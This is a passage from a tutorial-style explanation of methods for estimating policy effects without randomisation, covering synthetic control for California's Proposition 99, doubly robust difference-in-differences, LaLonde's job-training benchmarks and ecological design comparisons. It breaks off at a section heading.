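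With only one treated state, researchers often judge the result with a permutation test. They pretend that each untreated state in turn passed the law in 1988, build a synthetic version of it, and measure the gap that opens afterwards. A large later gap means little for a state that was hard to match even before 1989, so the test divides the mean squared gap after the law by the mean squared gap before it. In Mendez's run, California's mean squared gap is 387 after the law and 3.21 before it, which correspond to typical gaps of about 20 packs and 1.8 packs. The ratio of 120.5 is the highest of the 39 states, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026.

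That is the smallest p-value the test can produce with 39 states. With fewer than 20 units in total, the p-value could never be as low as 0.05. Interpreting it also requires assuming that, if the programme had no effect, any state would have been as likely as California to rank first. A top ranking only shows that something unusual happened to Californian cigarette sales after 1988, and another event in California in 1989 could have produced the same ranking.

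### Causes that nobody measured

The methods differ in what they assume about unobserved causes that change over time. Suppose smoking is becoming less socially acceptable. Let υ measure the strength of this change each year, and let γ be a state's response to it, in packs per unit of υ. Without the programme, each state's sales would be γ × υ plus a fixed amount and some noise.

In an invented example, υ averages 10 before 1989 and 30 afterwards. Each unit of υ cuts sales by 1 pack in the average state (γ = −1) and by 1.5 packs in California (γ = −1.5).

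Difference-in-differences removes the fixed amounts, and it removes the shared cause only if every group responds equally. Otherwise its bias is

(California's γ − average γ of the other states) × (average υ after − average υ before),

which here is −0.5 × 20 = −10 packs. It would report a reduction of 10 packs for a law that did nothing.

An interrupted time series can handle an unusual response because it uses California's own path, but υ must continue along the fitted trend. If the earlier trend implied an average υ of 22 after 1989, the bias would be −1.5 × (30 − 22) = −12. Even a change that affected every state equally would be counted as an effect of the programme.

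Synthetic control allows υ to follow any path, provided the chosen mix responds to it as California does. If the weighted average of γ is −1.5, the bias from this cause is zero, and if it is −1.4, the bias is −0.1 × 30 = −3. Because γ is unobserved, the analyst has to infer the match from the earlier path. That inference is reasonable when υ moved a good deal before 1989 and the mix tracked California throughout. It fails for a cause that first appeared in 1989, because the earlier data contain no trace of it. A close fit can also be partly accidental, because 38 weights can be combined in many ways to match 19 years of noise.

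### Weighting both states and years

Synthetic difference-in-differences, which Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Difference In Differences*, proposed, combines the two methods. It has three steps.

1. Choose weights for the untreated states so that their mix runs parallel to California before the law. The mix may sit at a different level, since the later subtraction removes any constant gap. A penalty on large weights spreads them over more states than synthetic control would use.
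2. Choose weights for the earlier years, using only the untreated states. The weighted average of a state's earlier sales should differ from its average after 1988 by the same constant in every state. Years that resemble the later period in this sense get more weight.
3. Subtract the weighted states' change from California's change, measuring both from the weighted earlier years.

Mendez's interactive guide *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences* reports that, for Proposition 99, the method puts almost all its time weight on 1986, 1987 and 1988 (0.37, 0.21 and 0.43). Ordinary difference-in-differences gives 1970 as much weight as 1988.

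In the invented example, the bias is now a product of two mismatches:

(California's γ − weighted γ) × (average υ after − weighted υ before).

If the mix has a γ of −1.4 and υ averaged 25 in the weighted years, the bias is −0.1 × 5 = −0.5 packs. Either set of weights can remove the bias on its own, because the product is zero when either factor is zero. Arkhangelsky and colleagues describe this as a type of double robustness. It still assumes that a few shared causes drive every state, and weights that fit the past may not match γ or υ well.

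Their simulations test the method on data where the true effect is zero. They fit a model with four shared causes to average wages in American states and generate artificial outcomes from it. States adopt a simulated policy with probabilities based on which real states had certain minimum wage laws, so adoption is related to the shared causes. The figures below are root mean squared errors, with outcomes scaled to have a variance of 1.

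| Simulated setting | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ten treated states | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| One treated state | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.126 |
| Up to ten, every state responds equally | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

Difference-in-differences is slightly better than the other methods in the last row, where parallel trends holds, and much worse in the other rows. The new method's advantage over synthetic control is small with one treated state, and for unemployment rates synthetic control was slightly better (0.184 against 0.191). The test also favours methods that account for shared causes, because the artificial outcomes come from a model that includes them.

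### Five estimates for California

Arkhangelsky and colleagues apply five methods to the Californian data, two of which are less familiar. Synthetic control with an intercept allows a constant gap between California and its synthetic control, but weights all earlier years equally. Matrix completion takes a table of sales by state and year, treats the sales California would have had without treatment after 1988 as missing entries, and fills them in from patterns in the rest of the table. The last column is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

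| Method | Estimate (packs per head per year) | Standard error | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.3 | 17.7 | −62.0 to +7.4 |
| Matrix completion | −20.2 | 11.5 | −42.7 to +2.3 |
| Synthetic control | −19.6 | 9.9 | −39.0 to −0.2 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −15.6 | 8.4 | −32.1 to +0.9 |
| Synthetic control with an intercept | −11.1 | 9.5 | −29.7 to +7.5 |

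The largest estimate is also the least believable. California's average fell by about 56 packs and the other states' by a little under 29, and difference-in-differences attributes the gap to the programme. But sales in California and the other states were visibly not following parallel trends before 1989. The straight-line projection gives nearly the same answer, −28.3, but this is weak confirmation because neither method allows for how fast California's sales were already falling when the programme began.

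The other four methods all adapt to the earlier data, but their estimates still range from −11 to −20. Synthetic control normally needs a mix of states that matches both the level and the movements of California's sales, which restricts the states it can use. Adding an intercept changes the estimate by 8.5 packs. The mix then only has to move in parallel with California, and the method subtracts the average remaining gap over the 19 years. Synthetic difference-in-differences also allows a constant gap, but it measures that gap almost entirely over the last three of those years and spreads the weights over more states. Each of these choices is defensible, and the data do not show which is right.

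Technical settings also affect the estimates. The November 2020 draft of *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2020) reported −13.4 for its own method, using a penalty on large weights that was less than a third of its later size. That estimate changed by 2.2 packs between drafts, while those for the two older methods barely changed. Mendez (2026), in *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences in Stata*, reproduces the later figures with different software, getting −15.60, −19.48 and −27.35 for the three main methods.

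The standard errors come from a placebo method, which drops California, assigns the law to untreated states at random and measures how much the resulting estimates vary. There are few alternatives with a single treated state. Clarke, Pailañir and colleagues (2023) explain in *Synthetic Difference In Differences Estimation* that the jackknife, which leaves out one unit at a time, is undefined when there is only one treated unit, and that the bootstrap may be unreliable. The placebo method assumes that California's sales are as noisy as those of the other states. A large state's average could well be steadier than a small one's, in which case these standard errors are too large.

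Of the five intervals, only the one for synthetic control excludes zero, and only barely. Choosing synthetic control for that reason would be a mistake. The overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the methods agree either, because all five use the same Californian sales and their errors are related. The argument from earlier trends justifies setting aside the estimate of −27.3, but it doesn't help choose between −15.6 and −19.6, and the simulated advantage of 0.063 over 0.072 is too small to decide between them. The four remaining estimates are reductions of 16 to 25 percent from what each method implies Californians would otherwise have bought.

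### An estimate that is right under either assumption

Sun, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control*, construct a single estimator that is valid if either parallel trends or a synthetic-control condition holds, so the analyst need not know which one does. They consider a survey of many individuals in each of several groups, such as households within states, with one group treated in the final period.

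Parallel trends here means that, between the last two periods, the treated group would have changed by the same amount as every comparison group. The synthetic-control condition requires a fixed set of weights, adding up to 1, that reproduces the treated group's untreated average in every period, including the last. Neither condition implies the other. Leaving out individual characteristics, the estimate is

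treated group's change − Σ wᵢ × comparison group i's change,

where the weights come from the earlier periods. Under parallel trends, all the comparison groups change by the right amount, so any weights adding up to 1 give the right answer, however badly they fit the past. Under the synthetic-control condition, the weighted groups match the treated group's untreated average in both of the last two periods, so they also match its change.

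The same formula equals the synthetic-control estimate minus the gap that remained in the last period before treatment. If the weights fit that period perfectly, the two estimates are identical. In Arkhangelsky and colleagues' terms, the formula puts all the pre-treatment weight on the last period, so the estimate may be distorted if that period was unusual.

This differs from averaging two finished estimates. In this example, a chat service's harmful outputs again fall from 50 to 30 per 10,000 conversations after it adds a filter, but there are now two unfiltered services, A and B. The earlier data give them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, while difference-in-differences weights them equally. The three cases are invented.

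- In the first case, A and B both fall by 6, as the filtered service would have done, but their weighted mix stood at only 46 before the filter.
- In the second, A falls by 10 and B by 2. The mix goes from 50 to 42, exactly as the filtered service would have done.
- In the third, A and B again fall by 10 and 2, but the mix goes from 47 to 39, and the filtered service would have fallen by 12.

| Which assumption holds | True effect | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Average of the two | Doubly robust |
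|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends only | −14 | −14 | −10 | −12 | −14 |
| Synthetic control only | −12 | −14 | −12 | −13 | −12 |
| Neither | −8 | −14 | −9 | −11.5 | −12 |

When only one of the two assumptions is true, the average of the two estimates has half the bias of the wrong one. The doubly robust estimator does not identify which assumption is true, but it is unbiased in either case because it is built so that either one is sufficient.

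When both fail, that protection is gone. The bias is the change the treated group would have had without treatment minus the weighted change of the comparison groups, which is −12 − (−8) = −4 in the last row. This is not necessarily smaller than the bias of the simpler methods. In this example, the plain average has a slightly smaller bias and synthetic control has the smallest, but other numbers could change the order.

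Comparing the changes in A and B partly tests parallel trends. If A falls by 10 and B by 2, and sampling noise cannot explain the difference, parallel trends is false in the form that Sun and colleagues use, and the estimate depends entirely on the synthetic-control condition. Equal changes in A and B would be encouraging but would not prove that the filtered service would have changed by the same amount.

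The method also needs at least as many periods as comparison groups to identify the weights, which become unstable if the comparison groups' earlier paths are too alike. Sun and colleagues apply the method to Alaska's minimum wage rise of 2003 and find no statistically significant immediate effect on family income. The Californian data have too few periods, with 38 comparison states and only 20 years up to the end of 1989. An analyst would first have to discard about half of the states, and Sun and colleagues recommend doing so on the basis of earlier studies or knowledge of the subject.

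## How close the estimators come to the results of trials

The Californian data leave four defensible estimates and no way to tell which is closest to the truth. When someone has also run a randomised trial of the same intervention, researchers can test an estimator with a within-study comparison. They keep the trial's treated group, replace its randomised control group with an outside comparison group, apply the estimator, and compare the estimate with the trial's result.

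As in the filter example, an estimate's bias is the true counterfactual minus the estimator's value for it. Here the control group's average stands in for the true counterfactual, so the comparison measures only how well the estimator predicted the control group's average outcome. The treated group's outcomes cancel out. Calónico and Smith (2015) point out in *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration* that an analyst can therefore also leave out the treated group and compare the control group directly with the outside group. Neither group received the programme, so any "effect" the estimator finds between them is bias or noise.

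### LaLonde's test of a job-training programme

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known within-study comparison in 1986. He used the National Supported Work demonstration, an American programme of the 1970s that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of supervised work and then helped them find ordinary jobs. The women were long-term welfare recipients, and the men were former drug addicts, ex-offenders or school dropouts. About 6,600 people in ten cities took part in the randomised evaluation, but follow-up was incomplete. LaLonde's samples had 297 trained men with 425 controls, and 600 trained women with 585 controls.

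In the trial, training raised men's annual earnings by $886 in 1978 and women's by $851 in 1979, in 1982 dollars. The standard errors were $476 and $307, so the benchmarks are uncertain.

LaLonde then replaced the controls with people from two national surveys. One was the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows the same households over many years. The other was a version of the Current Population Survey (CPS) that included social security records of earnings. Neither sample resembled the trainees. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 for the CPS men and $19,000 for the PSID men.

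The table gives some of LaLonde's results, which Imbens and Xu (2024) reprint in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The before-after row is calculated from the same figures and is not one of his estimates.

| Estimator | Men, PSID | Men, CPS | Women, PSID | Women, CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 886 | 886 | 851 | 851 |
| Before-after | 2,910 | 2,910 | 3,810 | 3,810 |
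| Post-only comparison | −15,578 | −8,870 | −3,357 | −3,363 |
| Difference-in-differences | 425 | 1,714 | 3,097 | 3,578 |
| Lagged-outcome adjustment | −2,380 | −1,543 | 1,746 | 1,214 |
| Adjustment for all recorded characteristics | −1,228 | −805 | 2,097 | 1,041 |

With the real control group, all seven of LaLonde's regression methods estimated that training raised men's annual earnings by between $662 and $897. When survey respondents replaced the control group, the estimates from the same methods ranged from −$15,578 to $1,714. Imbens and Xu note that the standard errors were often modest and that tests of fit did little to identify the better models. An analyst without the trial could easily have reported that training reduced these men's earnings by more than $1,000 a year.

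The post-only comparison fails because the trainees were much poorer than the survey men before the programme began. The before-after estimate is too high because the trainees' earnings would have recovered anyway. Control men, who had no training, earned $2,063 more in 1978 than in 1975, and control women earned $2,942 more in 1979 than in 1975. People enter such programmes when they are out of work, so their earnings are unusually low at that point (the "Ashenfelter dip") and tend to rise afterwards through regression to the mean. Here, that rise inflates the estimated effect more than threefold for men and more than fourfold for women.

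With the trial's results, we can also calculate how much of the initial gap would have lasted without the programme, which is normally unobservable. That share is the after-period gap minus the trial's effect, divided by the before-period gap. For men and the PSID, it is (−15,578 − 886) / −15,997, or 1.03. The next table compares it with the slope that lagged-outcome adjustment used. Difference-in-differences always uses 1.

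| Comparison | Share of the gap that lasted | Slope in lagged-outcome adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Men, PSID | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| Men, CPS | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Women, PSID | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Women, CPS | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Sampling error in the trial could move the shares by up to about 0.1. Even so, almost all of the men's gap persisted, while the women's shrank by more than a third. Difference-in-differences is therefore better for men and lagged-outcome adjustment is better for women, although the programme and the two surveys were the same. An analyst could not have learned this from the slopes, which are similar for both sexes.

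Ding and Li's bracketing result suggests treating the two methods as bounds, but that works only if the true share lies between the slope and 1, which it does in only one of the four rows. Sampling error could explain the misses in two of the other three rows, but probably not in the one for women and the PSID.

LaLonde also tried to build more suitable comparison groups, including one of CPS men who were not working in March 1976 and whose 1975 income was below the poverty line. Their 1975 earnings were within $337 of the trainees', a gap smaller than its standard error, so the groups looked well matched. But because these men were chosen when their incomes were low, their earnings were likely to rise afterwards. They rose by $4,548, more than twice the rise among the trial's controls, so difference-in-differences estimated an effect of −$1,637. Adjusting for all recorded characteristics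 gave +$1,466 with the same men.

LaLonde had slightly more success with a two-step method that first models who enters the programme and then uses that model to correct the earnings comparison. With comparison groups drawn from surveys, its estimates ran from −$1,333 to $213 for men and from $439 to $1,747 for women. The estimates depended on which variables he assumed to affect participation but not earnings, and he had no clear reason to prefer one set. He concluded that non-experimental evaluations of training may contain "large and unknown biases".

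### Matching, and which men to keep

Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba gave a more hopeful answer in 1999. They thought LaLonde's regressions had failed because most of the survey men were nothing like the trainees, so the estimates relied on extrapolation. They therefore estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that a person with his characteristics is in the treated group, from age, schooling, race, marital status and past earnings. They compared trainees with survey men who had similar scores and left out the other survey men, who were the great majority.

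Dehejia and Wahba also wanted two years of earlier earnings, because one bad year could mean that a man had just lost his job or that he had been out of work for a long time. Only 185 trainees and 260 controls in LaLonde's sample had usable records for 1974. The trial benchmark for this subsample was $1,794, twice the original figure. Matching gave estimates of $1,589 with the CPS and $1,869 with the PSID.

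Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does matching overcome LaLonde's critique of nonexperimental estimators?*, tested whether this success was general. They applied the matching models to LaLonde's full sample of men and to a smaller subsample of their own, and found the estimates highly sensitive to the variables in the propensity score and to the choice of sample. Of their estimators, the one that combined matching with difference-in-differences performed best. They attributed this to the fact that it removes biases that stay constant over time, such as those from comparing men in different places.

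In his reply, *Practical propensity score matching*, Dehejia (2005) objected that Smith and Todd had used propensity-score models built for other samples. He fitted a new model to each combination of sample and survey, choosing squared terms and interactions until the matched groups had similar characteristics. He did not use the outcomes to choose them. As a check, he applied each model to the samples it was not built for.

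| Sample of men | Trainees | Trial | Own model: CPS, PSID | Models built for other samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde | 297 | 886 | 880, 863 | −1,419 to 247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba | 185 | 1,794 | 1,589, 1,869 | 1,283 to 1,991 |
| Smith and Todd | 108 | 2,717 | 2,705, 2,711 | −77 to 1,494 |

Four of the six estimates from the tailored models are within $25 of the trial's estimate. Their standard errors range from about $800 to $1,500, so agreement this close must be partly due to chance, and researchers should not expect it from matching in general. Dehejia argued that a careful researcher without a trial would have accepted matching for the Dehejia–Wahba sample but rejected it for two other samples after noticing how unstable the estimates were there.

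Using instability this way is reasonable, but it would have meant rejecting four estimates that happened to be almost exactly right. The exchange also left open whether a stable estimate can be trusted. Dehejia's defence depends on selection in the Dehejia–Wahba sample working through recorded characteristics, and stability cannot show that it does.

The benchmarks in the table rise from $886 to $2,717 because each sample contains different men, chosen by characteristics recorded before training. Each benchmark therefore estimates a different effect. An analyst who discards treated units to get a cleaner comparison also changes the estimand, as well as the estimate.

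### Estimates that agree and are still wrong

Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data using ten estimators, including several that use machine learning. Most assume *unconfoundedness*, which is ignorability given all recorded characteristics rather than past outcomes alone. Here those characteristics include age, schooling, race and marital status.

They first checked *overlap*, meaning whether every kind of trainee has counterparts in the comparison group. Many trainees had none, so the researchers trimmed the data by removing people without close counterparts, and matched each remaining trainee to one man from the survey. With the CPS and the Dehejia–Wahba trainees, this removed 21 of the 185 trainees and changed the trial's benchmark to $1,911. The estimates then clustered around that figure.

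The other combinations were less encouraging:

- With the PSID and the same trainees, estimates from the full data ran from $4 to $2,420. Trimming brought them closer together, but all of them were negative, against a trial benchmark of $306 for the men who remained. The standard errors were too large to rule out chance.
- With LaLonde's original men, most estimators fell within a fairly narrow range once overlap was adequate. Most of the estimates were negative, although the trial had found a gain.
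- With the women and the PSID, many estimates were close to the benchmark, but their standard errors were often large.

When the groups overlap, methods that share an assumption tend to give similar answers whether or not the assumption is true. If ten such methods agree, an analyst learns that the choice among them hardly matters, but not whether unconfoundedness, which most of them depend on, holds.

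Most later studies of method rely on pairing the CPS with the Dehejia–Wahba trainees, which is an unusually favourable combination. Even there, the estimates are accurate partly because errors offset each other. Imbens and Xu estimated effects separately for men with different characteristics. With the trial's controls, these ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the full CPS comparison group, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter were negative, yet the average was close to the benchmark. Trimming made the separate estimates agree much better with the trial's, so poor overlap caused much of the disagreement.

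Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, estimating the training's effect on 1975 earnings, which it could not have changed because it had not yet begun. They adjusted for 1974 earnings and the other characteristics. When they used the trial's control group, the estimates were near zero, as they should be. When they used a comparison group from either survey, every estimator gave a large negative "effect", and trimming did not remove it.

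The placebo test uses 1975 earnings as the outcome, so it cannot adjust for them. A failure may mean only that 1975 earnings are an important difference between the groups, in which case the main analysis, which does adjust for them, could still be sound. It may also mean that something unrecorded, such as perseverance, separates trainees from survey men in every year. The CPS estimates were close to the trial result despite failing the test, so a failure does not always mean that an estimate is wrong. But an analyst without the trial would have had no good reason to believe those estimates.

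LaLonde ran a cruder version of this test in 1986 and found a similar problem. Among men, after adjustment for age, schooling and race, the trainees already earned $7,624 less than the PSID group in 1975. For the women, Imbens and Xu used the number of children in 1975 as a placebo outcome, and that test failed too.

Imbens and Xu also examined a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which measured how the size of a prize affected later earnings. Winners of large and small prizes differed somewhat beforehand, perhaps because some bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. But the data included six earlier years of earnings for adjustment and placebo tests, and the placebo results supported unconfoundedness. The assumption is credible here because people won the money in a lottery and because the earnings record is longer, advantages that were not available for Supported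 Work.

Imbens and Xu draw five lessons from the four decades since LaLonde. Researchers should begin with how people came to be treated, and check overlap before estimating anything. They should use propensity scores to diagnose and improve the comparison, preferably combined with a model of the outcome. They should also examine how effects vary between people and routinely run placebo tests. Only examining how people came to be treated and running placebo tests help to establish whether the identifying assumption is true.

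### Forty-nine ecological datasets

All the results so far come from one programme, which researchers have reanalysed for four decades. Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, compared designs on a much larger scale, using 49 datasets from studies of environmental interventions and threats. Each dataset had measurements from before and after the intervention or threat, at affected and unaffected sites. Many covered several species or measures, so there were about 1,000 outcomes in all.

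Full data of this kind let an analyst imitate weaker designs by discarding some of the data. Dropping the unaffected sites leaves a before-after study, and dropping the earlier measurements leaves a post-only comparison. An analyst who keeps all the data can use either difference-in-differences or lagged-outcome adjustment.

In the datasets without randomisation, the choice of design often changed the answer.

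| Pair of estimators | One estimate more than twice the size of the other | Opposite signs | Opposite signs, both statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences and post-only | 61% | 30% | 1% |
| Difference-in-differences and lagged-outcome | 58% | 27% | 0% |
| Difference-in-differences and before-after | 61% | 25% | 1% |
| Lagged-outcome and post-only | 18% | 8% | 0% |
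| Before-after and post-only | 71% | 37% | 2% |

The last column helps correct the impression given by the others. Many of the estimates were too noisy for their signs to mean much, and clear contradictions were rare.

To separate bias from sampling error, Christie and colleagues modelled each estimate as the sum of the true effect, the design's bias and sampling error. They assumed that each design's bias averages zero across datasets and estimated its standard deviation. A larger standard deviation means that the design tends to be further from the truth, in either direction.

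| Estimator | Bias, randomised datasets | Bias, non-randomised datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Lagged-outcome adjustment | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Post-only comparison | 0.005 | 0.091 |
| Before-after | 0.773 | 0.645 |

The scale is logarithmic, so a bias of 0.645 multiplies or divides the estimated ratio by about 1.9. The true effects in the non-randomised datasets had a standard deviation of 0.700, so a before-after estimate was typically wrong by almost as much as the effects varied.

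The evidence against before-after studies is strong because it also appears in the randomised datasets, where sites received the intervention by lottery and the randomised comparison provides a proper benchmark. The ranking of the other three designs is much less secure because it comes from the non-randomised datasets, which have no trial to check against. Christie and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions cannot be verified without one. The model can only infer bias from disagreement between designs. If the unaffected sites were going to improve faster than the affected ones anyway, all three estimators that use those sites could make the same mistake, and their agreement would make them look accurate in the model.

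The differences are also small enough to be artefacts. Randomisation makes difference-in-differences unbiased, yet its estimated bias in the randomised datasets is 0.029. Christie and colleagues suggest that subtracting the earlier data added noise. If noise can produce 0.029, the gap between 0.017 and 0.049 is weak evidence for preferring difference-in-differences to lagged-outcome adjustment. The 95 percent intervals for all three estimators also overlap. In the non-randomised datasets, the reported standard errors had to be multiplied by about 1.8 in the model, and some of what is counted there as sampling error may be bias that the designs share.

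Christie and colleagues found their datasets by searching for studies with before-and-after data at both kinds of site. Researchers may have collected such data where they expected the sites to differ, which would exaggerate the weaknesses of the simpler designs. Most researchers nevertheless use the simpler designs. Randomised studies and non-randomised studies with both earlier data and a comparison group together made up 23 percent of 4,260 studies of conservation measures, and an average of 36 percent of the studies in 32 reviews of social programmes.

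### From old benchmarks to a new case

The two bodies of evidence differ on which simple design is worse. In LaLonde's data, the before-after estimate is off from the trial result by $2,000 to $3,000, and the post-only comparison by $4,000 to $16,000. In the ecological data, the before-after estimate is far worse and the post-only comparison does fairly well. The comparison groups largely explain this. LaLonde compared former addicts and school dropouts with ordinary American workers, whereas ecologists usually look for unaffected sites that resemble the affected ones. Animal and plant numbers can also change greatly from year to year for reasons unrelated to any intervention. A ranking of methods from one field is therefore a poor guide to how they will rank in another.

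The direction of bias is sometimes predictable within a field. Post-only estimates were too low in all four columns of LaLonde's results, as one would expect for a programme that enrols poor people. Difference-in-differences estimates were too high in three of the four, because the trainees' earnings were recovering from a temporary drop.

The second pattern is less dependable. Imbens and Xu's averages for the Dehejia–Wahba trainees imply difference-in-differences estimates of $3,621 with the CPS and $2,327 with the PSID, both above the benchmark of $1,794. With the PSID, the estimate is therefore $461 too low for LaLonde's full sample of men but $533 too high for the Dehejia–Wahba subsample. Both errors could be noise, but they give little reason to correct a new estimate by a standard amount.

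A harder problem is that within-study comparisons exist only where someone managed to run a trial. Calónico and Smith list others, based on trials of smaller school classes in Tennessee, a welfare programme in Canada and cash transfers in Mexico. In each, officials could treat some families or classes and not others, which gave researchers many treated units and a pool of untreated ones. In such programmes it is also more plausible that treating one person leaves everyone else's outcome unchanged, which Calónico and Smith assume when they define the comparison. A national sugar levy has no untreated citizens, and Scotland's minimum alcohol price has a single treated unit, so an estimator's record with hundreds of trainees is little guide to its error with one country.

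The reasons for treatment also differ. Supported Work admitted only people who were out of work and had held a regular job for no more than three of the previous six months. Their earnings had little room to fall, so a before-after study was bound to overstate the benefit. A parliament might pass an alcohol law because deaths have been rising for a decade. If deaths would have kept rising without the law, a before-after study would understate its benefit, and an analyst who lowered the estimate because such studies overstated the benefit of job training would make the error worse.

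## Choosing one estimator

An estimator's record in old trials is a weak guide to a new case. It is more useful to know why some people or places got the treatment and others did not. If recent outcomes alone decided who was treated, treated and untreated units with the same recent outcomes would have fared alike on average without the treatment, so adjusting for lagged outcomes is the natural choice. If lasting differences between the groups decided it, the gap in their outcomes would probably have persisted without the treatment, which makes parallel trends more plausible. An analyst can look for the reason in eligibility rules, application forms and interviews with officials before computing any estimates.

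### The drop in earnings before job training

In job training, recent outcomes and lasting differences between trainees and other workers both matter. In 1972 the economist Orley Ashenfelter went to run an evaluation office at the US Department of Labor, which linked the records of a federal training programme to Social Security data on earnings. In *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor*, Ashenfelter (2014) recalls that trainees earned less than a random sample of workers both before and after training, so he compared the changes in the two groups' earnings. He describes this as the origin of difference-in-differences in labour economics. But trainees' earnings had fallen sharply just before they enrolled, a drop now called the Ashenfelter dip, so the estimate depended on which years he counted as "before". He concluded that only randomisation could solve the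 problem credibly. His best-known paper on the dip appeared in 1978.

These invented figures show which estimator the dip biases, and in which direction. Year 0 is the last year before training, and the analyst measures the result in year 2. Comparison workers earn an average of $14,000 in both years. Those who earned $10,000 less than average in year 0 earned $6,000 less than average in year 2, a slope of 0.6. The true effect of training is a $1,000 increase in earnings.

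| What decided who enrolled | Trainees, year 0 | Year 2 without training | Year 2 with training | Difference-in-differences | Lagged-outcome adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 earnings only | 4,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | +5,000 | +1,000 |
| Lasting differences only | 8,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | +1,000 | −1,400 |
| Both | 4,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | +4,000 | 0 |

If enrolment depended only on year 0 earnings, difference-in-differences wrongly counts the trainees' recovery to $8,000 as an effect of training. If enrolment depended only on lasting differences between trainees and non-trainees, the trainees' earnings had not dipped, and lagged-outcome adjustment wrongly predicts a recovery to $10,400.

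The last row is closest to real training programmes. The dip makes the difference-in-differences estimate too high, and the trainees' lasting disadvantage makes the lagged-outcome estimate too low. In *Analysis of the bias of Matching and Difference-in-Difference under alternative earnings*, Chabé-Ferret simulated job training with realistic parameter values and found that matching on past earnings generally underestimates the effect. The error shrinks with matching on more years of past earnings.

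The dip also explains why Ashenfelter's estimates depended on the baseline. Suppose the trainees in the last row earned $7,500, $7,000, $6,000 and $4,000 in the four years up to year 0. With those years as baselines, difference-in-differences gives +$500, +$1,000, +$2,000 and +$4,000 respectively. The baseline two years before year 0 is right because the temporary loss was as large then as it would have been two years after year 0 without training. Chabé-Ferret shows that difference-in-differences is consistent when selection bias is symmetric in this way. But researchers can't know that earnings would have recovered as fast as they fell, because they don't observe what the trainees would have earned without training.

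Low earnings may also be too crude an explanation of why people enrol. In *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, Heckman and Smith found that changes in labour-force status, such as becoming unemployed, drive participation more than changes in earnings do. Someone who lost a good job in the spring can have the same annual earnings as someone who worked part-time all year, but their prospects differ. Using their participation model in matching and in conditional difference-in-differences greatly reduced selection bias.

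### A default when the reason is unclear

Analysts often can't choose on these grounds because they know too little about how treatment was assigned. Park and Sasaki (2026), in *Choosing A Headline Estimand from Matching, DID, and Hybrid Designs*, found 77 articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that estimated effects from data over time. About 70 percent used difference-in-differences, roughly a third adjusted for lagged outcomes, and just over a tenth used a hybrid of the two. More than a quarter used more than one of these approaches.

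The hybrid matches units on an earlier outcome and then compares their changes from a later baseline. It assumes that, without treatment, treated and untreated units with the same earlier outcome would have changed equally. Park and Sasaki recommend it as the headline estimate when the analyst cannot tell which method's assumption is true. They show that matching gives the lowest estimate, difference-in-differences the highest and the hybrid one in between if the treated group would have had worse outcomes than the comparison group even without treatment, and if untreated outcomes do not follow an explosive path.

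Suppose the estimates are 0, 2,500 and 4,000, and one of them is right. Choosing 0 or 4,000 risks an error of 4,000, while choosing the hybrid estimate of 2,500 risks an error of at most 2,500. The hybrid is therefore the *minimax-regret* choice, meaning the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best available choice.

It is a reasonable way to choose a default, but it does not make the hybrid's assumption more credible. The hybrid offers protection only because its estimate is in the middle, so an estimate of 3,900 would offer hardly any. The guarantee also does not apply if all three assumptions are false. The choice of estimator can also determine whether an effect is statistically significant. Park and Sasaki cite a dispute in which critics replaced a published study's hybrid with ordinary difference-in-differences, kept most other details the same, and found that the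 positive effect was no longer significant.

### Tests away from the counterfactual

Analysts also choose between estimators by testing them on an earlier period or a different outcome, because they cannot observe the counterfactual.

The most common test checks whether the two groups were already changing at different rates before the intervention. If they were, something other than the intervention was moving them apart. But according to the documentation for did, a software package for difference-in-differences, parallel trends can hold before treatment and fail afterwards, or fail before and hold afterwards. The second happened in the training example, where the gap between trainees and comparison workers widened every year before training, yet the estimate from two years before year 0 was exactly right.

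If the analyst applies a false intervention date to the same data, the estimated effect should be zero. Suppose the analyst pretends that training began two years early and compares year 0 with two years before. Difference-in-differences then gives a false effect of −$3,000, which correctly indicates a problem. But the real estimate, measured from year 0, is $4,000, which is $3,000 too high. Subtracting the false effect to correct it would give $7,000, which is further from the true effect of $1,000.

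An outcome that the intervention cannot affect can help show whether something else changed after the intervention began. Suppose hospital admissions for appendicitis fell in Scotland relative to England after minimum alcohol pricing began. Scottish hospitals might have changed how they record admissions, which would distort the alcohol figures too. If appendicitis admissions had not changed, a recording change would be less likely, but young Scots might still have been losing interest in drinking for reasons unrelated to the policy.

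Analysts can also hide the last few years before the intervention, fit each estimator to the earlier data, and use it to forecast the hidden years. They can then use the size of the errors to rank estimators as well as to reject them. *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings to Estimate the Effect of Training* describes a related check on people who entered a federal training programme in 1976. The researchers modelled earnings in a comparison group, added a simple model of who enrols, and predicted the trainees' whole earnings histories. They then compared the predictions with what trainees had earned before training. Accurate forecasts show that a method works in ordinary years, but not that it can handle a new influence that arrives with the intervention.

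### Why a passed test is weak evidence

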